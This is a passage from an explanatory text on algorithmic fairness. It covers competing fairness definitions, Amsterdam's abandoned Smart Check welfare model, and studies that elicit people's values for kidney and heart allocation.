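The two studies differ in subject, country and method, so they don't show that people changed their minds between 2019 and 2026. People may express different views when they judge pictures quickly than when they spend an hour comparing explained definitions. Luo and colleagues' 26 participants were mostly young and well educated, so we can't infer from the study what borrowers in general want. But it does give good reason to doubt that each person has one favourite definition that a survey could discover.

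Definitions of fairness can be hard to understand, which is one objection to letting people choose among them. Nine of Luo and colleagues' participants said learning the definitions took considerable time and effort. Participants still gave reasons for their choices, though, and an expert who understands the formulas may know less about how a wrongful refusal affects a family. People may also ask for combinations of definitions that no system can satisfy. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by telling participants that definitions might conflict and letting them rank their choices again.

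The objection that affected people disagree with one another is harder to answer. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) gives the example of a bank that wants its lending system to be impartial while clients want it to consider their personal circumstances. Refugees and locals could likewise each prefer the definition that disadvantages their own group least. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) recommends that studies of this kind take account of participants' stakes, experience and politics. That would help explain a disagreement, but the agency would still need a way to settle it. Gibin and colleagues call for negotiation, and argue that it will work only if experts give up some of their power over the result.

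### Changing what the prediction does

Green thinks the search for the right definition of fairness starts too late. He calls the usual method "formal algorithmic fairness" because it covers only the moment of decision, not how people came to differ or what happens to them afterwards.

His main argument is that a perfect predictor could still entrench injustice. In the United States, past and present discrimination has left Black people at higher risk of committing crimes, so even a program that never made a mistake would send more Black defendants to jail before trial. It would satisfy calibration and equal error rates, and of the five definitions it would fail only equal flagging rates. Many researchers would dismiss that failure as a reflection of real differences in risk.

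The same could happen with food aid. A perfect model would flag 300 refugee households and 120 local ones, with no false positives. But suppose a household loses its parcels as soon as anyone takes a day's casual work, and the law bars refugees from permanent jobs. Many of the 300 would then lose their food because of a restriction the government had imposed, and fairer error rates would not help them.

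Green recommends two kinds of reform. The "relational" response reduces the differences between groups before the decision, for instance by improving access to education, welfare and housing. The "structural" response reduces the harm that follows an unfavourable prediction. He reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies without observing an increase in reoffending. He would choose reforms first and then ask whether an algorithm could help, perhaps by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records.

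For the food-aid agency, the relational response might be to campaign for refugees' right to permanent work, and the structural response might be to phone flagged households instead of suspending their aid. The 140 flagged refugee families who still qualify would then get an unnecessary phone call but keep their food. Among families who still qualify, refugees would still be four times as likely as locals to be called, so the mathematical conflict would remain, but it would matter much less.

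A fair objection to relying on relational reform alone is that the agency has to decide what to do with its list on Monday, while changing employment law may take ten years. The objection is weaker against structural reform, since the agency could replace suspensions with phone calls almost at once. Green also accepts that formal methods are appropriate where the differences between groups don't reflect social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make such hierarchy worse.

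That concession is too narrow, though. An institution may face unjust differences that it cannot remove and a decision whose harm it cannot reduce. A health service with 120 kidneys for 1,000 patients can recruit more donors and improve dialysis, but for now most of the patients will go without a transplant. If its model makes more mistakes about poor patients than rich ones, the service should try to find out why, but in the meantime it will still have to decide which kinds of mistake to equalise between the two groups.

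## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam officials had to choose a definition of fairness for a real system and try to meet it. The system, Smart Check, was a model that flagged welfare applications likely to contain errors for investigators to review. It is a good test case because the city took most of the precautions that experts on responsible AI recommend, then let outsiders examine the results. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model and published a technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through interviews with people on both sides.

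Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences may not be meaningful.

### What the city hoped to do

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, which may delay money the applicants badly need. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

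The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to internal documents, it aimed to investigate fewer people but find a problem in a larger share of those cases, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than the caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the purpose was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

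Officials had good reason to be careful. National authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

A flag from Smart Check did not stop anyone's benefits. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public description of the system, lists three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The harm of a false alarm was therefore mostly stress, delay and loss of privacy.

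### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old cases

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether she had applied for benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

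The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The label, "worth investigating", depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that people could interpret it differently. The data also covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, so the model learned little about the ordinary applicants it would later score.

Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56. If the scores were calibrated, the rule for setting a threshold by how bad each kind of error is would make 0.56 suitable for a city that considers a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed problem (0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27). The scores were far from calibrated for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

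A rough correction shows how much this matters. Suppose exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7 per cent of real applications. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds gives

1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. A cut-off there makes sense only if a missed problem is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is hard to square with the city's wish to leave innocent people alone. The 9 per cent is only approximate, because caseworkers may have flagged too many or too few people, and the old cases were not a random sample. Still, nobody at city hall need have believed in either ratio. The number 0.56 does not reveal what the city thought about the two kinds of error.

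### Who had the better complaint

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| What to compare | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
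| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 177 of those flags were wrong. It flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 137 of those flags were wrong. Among applicants with nothing amiss in their applications, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to face an investigation. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to be innocent. Both complaints are about false positives, and both come from the same set of flags.

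The figures also imply different base rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. If 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants equals 43.88 per cent of those who needed no investigation, then about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed none and 60 per cent needed one. About 47 per cent of Dutch applicants needed one. Both shares are far above the 7 per cent that caseworkers flagged, so the table probably describes a sample with many more problem cases than an ordinary week's applications. Both shares also depend on the same disputed label.

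### The definition the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged (the third row of the table). Officials had considered how a needless investigation affects people and wanted each group to bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

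*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, contains a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. It separates systems that help people from those that may hurt them. For systems that may hurt people, developers choose whether fairness should cover everyone in a group, only the people flagged, or only the people who should have been left alone. According to the handbook, counting everyone has a practical advantage because staff need to know only how many flags were wrong and how many people applied, not how many problems the model missed.

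This choice can spread the burden equally between groups and still leave innocent people worse off in one group than in the other. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70 per cent, the same as the Dutch one. Only 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so those people would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants who needed none. Anyone who cares mainly about innocent individuals should prefer equal false positive rates.

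An earlier branch of the tree depends on whether the developers trust their labels. If they don't, it leads to counterfactual fairness, which means the result would be the same if only the applicant's nationality were different. Given what the city admitted about its labels, there was a case for taking that branch, although counterfactual fairness is much harder to test.

### A correction that did not last

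The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It showed both biases even though its inputs did not include nationality or gender.

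The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model's mistakes, theirs affected women and Dutch nationals more. So the model had not simply copied their prejudices, but their decisions may still have caused its opposite bias. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker suspicion, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and Dutch applicants would look safer in the training data than they were. This is conjecture, but it fits the lower Dutch base rate.

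To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, making some cases count for more than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups about 50 cases worth investigating. The team would then count harmless Western cases for less and harmless non-Western cases for more, so that each group still adds up to 100. A model trained on these data should be less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of a problem.

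The method worked on the older applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already been wrongly flagged at a higher rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened after the correction. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

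In the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than before, while the chance of an investigation finding something hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports thought a higher threshold would have dealt with the excess flags, but the reversed bias had no equally simple explanation.

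Some of the reversal may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women alike. The real group sizes and error rates may have differed, but a pilot of this size could not have settled whether a moderate bias was real.

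That helps explain why the city's account is milder. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' figures are compatible with the claim about bias but hard to reconcile with the claim about performance. The journalists' version is better supported, since they published their data and code.

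### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

After the reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shrank, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports considers this mathematically guaranteed wherever the groups' base rates differ, writing that reducing one bias "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

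The impossibility results show that certain gaps can't all be closed completely at the same time. They don't show that narrowing one gap must widen another, and Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose a better model, in every 1,000 applicants from each group, clears 40 of the non-Dutch people whom the first model wrongly flagged and finds 90 more Dutch applications that did need investigation. The base rates stay at 60 and 47 per cent.

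| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 4.0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.5 |

Every gap shrinks. The lower bound of Matsui Smola and Smola supports a similar conclusion. With these base rates and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants, the gap in flagging rates and the larger gap in error rates had to total at least 2.4 points. They totaled about 36, so the mathematical constraint accounted for very little of the inequality in that model.

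However, the imagined model would need better information about applicants, which reweighting doesn't provide. Reweighting only changes how a model uses the information it already has, so a gain on one measure often means a loss on another. Whack-a-mole is a reasonable description of what happened in Amsterdam, but such trade-offs aren't inevitable. A city in the same position should first ask whether better data or clearer labels would reduce several gaps at once. If collecting more data means intruding further into applicants' lives, the city may decide that the improvement doesn't justify the intrusion.

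### The people who wanted it stopped

Amsterdam had a standing body to consult on welfare, the Participation Council, made up of at most 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections the members raised. They thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of risk, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. They also objected to the city's use of algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

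In response to the Council, the developers fixed what they could, reducing the number of inputs and removing age. But in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The Council had no power to end the project, and the city went ahead with the approval of its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

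Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may be right, but its members also gave specific reasons, two months before the city's own tests found bias. The 3 per cent figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because Smart Check was meant to detect honest mistakes as well as fraud, and caseworkers were already screening every application. A stronger version of the Council's argument about proportionality is that the city was asking people to accept a new use of their data before anyone had shown that it would help them.

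Members also disagreed with the city about what would help recipients. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted attention paid to benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants. The city could have acted on only some of these problems. A spokesperson said national law obliges municipalities to punish and leaves them little room for their own policy.

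The elected city council had even less say before the pilot. It learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after about four years of work and in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that councillors were "being informed" instead of voting. The city had decided whose wrongful investigations to count, and how, without a council vote. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker later said she would have considered using the money to hire more staff to talk to people in person. The projected savings would have repaid the money in about three months, so the gamble was not absurd when the project started.

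Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that it had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and had "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The pilot supports his point about detection, since it was so small that its results could barely settle a question about bias between men and women.

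De Zwart also doubted that a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. This objection applies more to crime prediction than to Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. He was more convincing in November 2023, when he advised the city to stop because it had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

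### Back to the caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning's team had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing but could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate.

Stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers, and the city's analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He noted that many of de Zwart's concerns about hidden, overlapping biases also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

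There are some reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers. One model scores every application, so a single flaw affects everyone, while caseworkers' individual prejudices may partly offset each other. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. But a city can examine a model in ways it can't examine a caseworker's hunch, and the bias among caseworkers came to light only because the city was building a model.

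Bias alone was therefore a poor reason to prefer the caseworkers, since the model's mistakes in the pilot were biased in the same direction as theirs. The better reason for stopping was that the pilot had shown no clear benefit to weigh against the risks. Stopping still left the caseworkers' bias in place, and Van der Vliet did not defend the old process. Asked about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the Council had always said it was there.

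### After the pilot

On 24 January 2024, city councillors abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Their decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The city would consult organisations that represent the people affected while it prepared a replacement. Councillors had a technical briefing on Smart Check in March and agreed on 17 April not to extend or develop it.

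Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff, as it did before the pilot.

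It is still disputed whether Dutch public bodies may profile people for risk without a specific law. In October 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator advised that they may if they meet five conditions. They must look for and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, check regularly whether it occurs anyway, and make sure that a person meaningfully reviews each case before it has consequences. The profiling must not automatically have other serious effects, and the people concerned must be able to know about it. The cabinet accepted this advice. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, calls the advice questionable, arguing in part that the regulator overlooked further requirements in European human rights law.

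Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urging public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, van Trigt (2026) reports in a Dutch magazine on public administration. A ban would rule out another Smart Check, but someone would still have to decide which applications to investigate, as caseworkers in Amsterdam now do again.

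## Finding out what people value

Amsterdam's Participation Council made its view of Smart Check clear in a letter, but an objective function has to be stated mathematically. Researchers who work on elicitation (finding out what people value) have tried to get answers precise enough for software to use.

### Four ways of asking

The health service with 120 kidneys a year for 1,000 patients wants to know how people would weigh the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant against the years she has already waited. It could ask them to rate how much each should count on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings are quick to collect, but someone who gives both a 9 hasn't said what to do when the two conflict, and one person's 9 may mean the same as another's 6.

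In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two options, such as a patient who would gain ten more years and a patient who has waited four years longer. Choosing is easier than inventing a number, and it makes people face the conflict. But one answer reveals little, so the service would need many.

In an interview, people can give their reasons and raise points the service never thought of. But interviews take much longer, and two researchers may interpret the same conversation differently. In deliberation, people hear evidence and discuss the question with one another before they answer. This suits subjects on which few people have a settled view, probably including kidney allocation. But the result depends on who attends and who talks most, and people who did not attend might not share the views that come out of a good discussion.

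These methods work well together. The service could use interviews to find out which considerations matter, and comparisons to find out how much.

### Turning comparisons into weights

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score s, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

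If A scores 3 and B scores 1, we would expect people to choose A over B 75 per cent of the time. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 30 and 10 would give the same prediction.

A service can't collect comparisons for every patient who might ever join its list. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues therefore use a version that builds the scores from patients' features. With two features, it is

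log(P / (1 − P)) = β₁ × (difference in years gained) + β₂ × (difference in years waited),

where log is the natural logarithm and each β is the weight of one feature. Suppose 100 volunteers each answer three questions (the numbers are invented).

| Patient A compared with patient B | Volunteers who choose A | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Would gain 10 more years, has waited equally long | 88 | 86 |
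| Would gain equally many years, has waited 4 years longer | 77 | 79 |
| Would gain 6 more years, has waited 3 years less | 50 | 53 |

The answers to the first question alone would give β₁ = log(88/12) / 10, or about 0.20. The answers to the second would give β₂ = log(77/23) / 4, or about 0.30. With those weights, the right-hand side for the third question is 6 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.30, which means that 57 volunteers should choose A, but only 50 did. No pair of weights fits all three results exactly, so the software finds the pair that makes the whole set of answers most probable. Those weights are about 0.18 for a year of life and 0.33 for a year of waiting. A year of waiting therefore counts as much as 1.8 years of life, and the service can now score any patient.

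The weights omit some information that the service might want. A 50-50 split could mean that every volunteer found the choice difficult, or that two equal groups found it obvious but chose differently. The formula also gives the twentieth year of life gained the same weight as the first.

### An early attempt with kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, followed this process from the first question to a working algorithm, using surveys from 2016 and 2017. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are not a medical match. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

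The researchers first asked 100 online workers what a kidney allocation policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. The workers named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The researchers kept the three most popular attributes (age, health-related behaviour and general health) and dropped the rest, including whether the patient had dependants.

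Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The healthy young light drinker won 94 per cent of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker in remission won 6 per cent.

The most popular patient had a Bradley-Terry score of 1.00, and the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.24. With those scores, about 81 per cent of people would choose the first over the second. But a large majority can have a mild preference, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the scores don't show that saving the first is four times as important. The researchers also hadn't asked people whether one popular patient should come before two unpopular ones. They therefore used the scores only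 to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants.

In simulations, using the scores to break ties had a large effect on some patients' chances of a match. The ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of patients of every type. With the scores, the most popular type got a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all the difference was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the results, so the exact weights mattered much less than the ranking. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

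### Which patient, or which results?

Freedman's volunteers chose between patients. The health service could instead describe the results of two policies over a year and ask people which results they prefer. One policy might produce 1,800 extra years of life and an average wait of six years, while the other might produce 1,500 extra years of life and an average wait of four.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue for asking people about results, because questions about patients confuse means with ends. They criticise an exercise used in designing American organ policy, in which people see pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and choose which should count for more in ranking patients. Most people have no view on distance itself. They care whether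 the heart arrives in good condition and how many patients survive, and an expert or a computer can better work out how much weight to give distance to achieve that.

A person who always favours the sickest patient may want to reduce deaths on the waiting list. But some very sick patients live only a short time after a transplant, so a policy that follows her answers might lose more years of life than she would accept. She could not see this from a series of choices between two patients.

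Questions about results also have a weakness, because they can miss objections to the means. Someone may think it wrong to penalise a patient for having been a heavy drinker, even if doing so would add years of life overall. She couldn't express that by comparing totals unless the researchers had included the treatment of drinkers among the results. So the service has reason to ask about results when it sets its aims, and about individual patients when it checks whether people find the resulting policy acceptable.

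### Twenty-six people and the heart waiting list

Zilberstein and colleagues tested their approach on the American donor heart allocation system, which is under review. They chose six objectives after talking to clinical experts. Each question showed two sets of results. In one, compared with option A, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from poor communities. People could choose A, B or "too close to call".

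The software chose each question based on earlier answers. It assumed that a person's score for a set of results is a weighted sum of the six objectives, and kept track of every set of weights that fitted that person's answers. Each new answer ruled out some of them, until the remaining sets were nearly the same. This took 40 questions on average and ranged from 17 to 74. The researchers prove that without some simplifying assumption, such as a weighted sum, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

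The researchers invited members of academic communities, and 26 people finished. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, which is one of many possible ways to combine them, and trained a policy to score as highly as possible on the average. They then simulated the policy on real records of donors and patients from April to December 2019. For comparison, they simulated three alternatives: the current policy, a simple rule that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years, and the best allocation a computer could find with full knowledge of future donors and patients.

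| Objective | Mean weight | Present policy | Most years gained | Policy trained on the 26 | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients still waiting | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
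| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score, as a share of the best possible | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.66 that makes the present policy look poor depends on the weights those 26 people chose. Patients, surgeons or people in the rural South might weigh the objectives differently and get different figures. Even with different weights, only someone who cares a good deal about distance would prefer the present policy, because in the simulation the new one did at least slightly better on every other objective. A more serious doubt is that the years of life are estimates from a statistical model. If the estimates are wrong, a policy that uses them to pick patients may look better than it is.

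Most of the improvement also came without the survey. The rule that maximises years of life reached 0.92, and using the survey raised that only to 0.95. But this small gain understates the difference for patients from disadvantaged communities. Under the trained policy, 662 in every 1,000 of them received a heart, compared with 608 under the years-of-life rule.

The weight of 0.09 for those patients depends partly on the range the researchers chose for this objective, so it doesn't show that people cared little about them. The software rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, and a weight describes the value of moving from the bottom of the chosen range to the top. Doubling the range would have roughly doubled the weight relative to the others, even if nobody's views had changed. People also disagreed. The weights for hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 but a standard deviation of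 0.16, so a few people must have cared about them far more than the rest did.

To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions chosen at random. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. Many of the misses were near-ties, and ignoring errors of up to 0.1 on the scoring scale raises the figure to 91.2 per cent. Thirteen people had also explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models. The models' best result was 79.2 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum on the same people. The difference is only four answers in 130, so it shows only that the simple formula did about as well as a much more flexible method.

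### Answers that change from day to day

All of this assumes that people would give the same answers next week. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people up to 60 questions a day about who should receive a kidney, on ten days over two weeks. They repeated six of the questions every day, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people were less likely to notice.

Nearly everyone gave the same answer each time to the three easy repeated questions, but answers to the hard ones varied more. In one hard question from the second study, the first patient would gain ten years, had waited five and looked after an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants, but was obese. Across all the sessions, people chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time. On this and two other hard questions, the 52 people in the analysis gave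 their own more frequent answer only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on average. Someone who does so 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on about one in four pairs of days (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24).

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. They changed their minds most when the weights fitted to each person's answers gave the two patients similar scores. Some may have been indifferent, in which case picking a different patient on a different day is not really inconsistent, though the choice would still matter to the patients.

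The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each day. Two models of the same person from different days matched on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people matched on 73 per cent. A day's answers are too few to pin down a model, so even an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly would have scored only 89 per cent. The small gap between 80 and 73 per cent therefore does not show that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers. The samples were small and included nobody who was waiting for a kidney.

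Unstable answers are a particular problem for software that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Such software tends to ask about close calls because they reveal most about where a person draws the line, but these are also the questions on which people waver most. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone using this method needs to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary and whether the model's assumptions suit them. The heart-transplant researchers took this into account when they chose their algorithm, which handled simulated errors better than another that needed about as many questions.

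A simple remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the same question on different days. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and her answers are independent from day to day, the majority of three answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time. But asking three times triples the work, and many people already give up early. For questions with an obvious answer, asking once is enough.

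### Aims that no single case reveals

A person's answers can be perfectly stable and still miss something they care about a great deal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show this for aims that concern a whole rule, such as giving each group its fair share. Amsterdam, for example, wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly between groups, and nobody could tell from one application whether the city was doing so.

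Suppose an agency has two deliveries of food, and each can go to village A or village B. A woman wants neither village to go without, so she gives an allocation rule 1 point if each village gets a delivery and 0 if one village gets both. The agency asks her where the first delivery should go, but doesn't tell her where the second is going. She should choose the village that won't get the second delivery. Since either village is equally likely to get it, her aim gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

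Suppose she also has family in village A. She gives 90 per cent of the weight to sharing and 10 per cent to helping her family. Sharing has no influence on her answers, so she leans towards A both times. Software that fits a model to those answers will represent her as caring only about village A and send both deliveries there. That scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 by her own standards, while one delivery to each village would have scored 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

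Flanigan and Si prove that when an aim cancels out exactly like this, no number of such questions can reveal how much it matters to the person. The proof assumes that she treats everything the rule might do elsewhere even-handedly, but real people probably make assumptions. If she believes that aid agencies usually neglect village B, her wish for fairness will show up in her answers as a preference for B, and the software can misread it. In a similar example, someone wants village A to get slightly more than half of the food, so she prefers A for each delivery, and the software sends everything there.

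Asking about results partly solves the problem. Participants in the heart-transplant study could see the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients and give it weight, which they couldn't have done by choosing between two patients. But they could do this only for the groups the researchers listed. A weighted sum also always counts a higher rate as better, so it can't represent the view of someone who wants poor and rich patients to have equal chances and would object to a gap in either direction.

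### Letting people say they can't decide

Most comparison surveys require an answer. Flanigan and Si think this hides the difference between two states of mind. A person may be indifferent because little is at stake for her, or torn because she has strong reasons on both sides. They add up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose the reasons for patient A come to 0.40 and those for patient B to 0.35. The difference of 0.05 is small compared with the total of 0.75, so she is torn. If the reasons come to 0.06 and 0.01, the difference is still 0.05, but the total is only 0.07, so she is indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats both cases alike.

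Interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues published in 2025 provide some evidence that people do feel torn. One participant, who had to choose between a patient with a dependant and another who would live ten years longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts. Their list of signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so 18 may be too high. Eight people showed such signs on at least two of their three comparisons.

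Someone who must answer anyway may simplify the problem, for instance by considering only the feature she cares about most. Flanigan and Si simulated software that took such answers at face value. On average, it overstated the weight of her most important feature by 0.13, where all the weights add up to 1. If she instead favoured whichever patient was most like herself, the weights shifted towards people like her. Over many decisions, the resulting rules typically lost little, between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the value at stake. But the worst single decision could lose between 17 and 39 per cent of the most that could be at stake in any decision.

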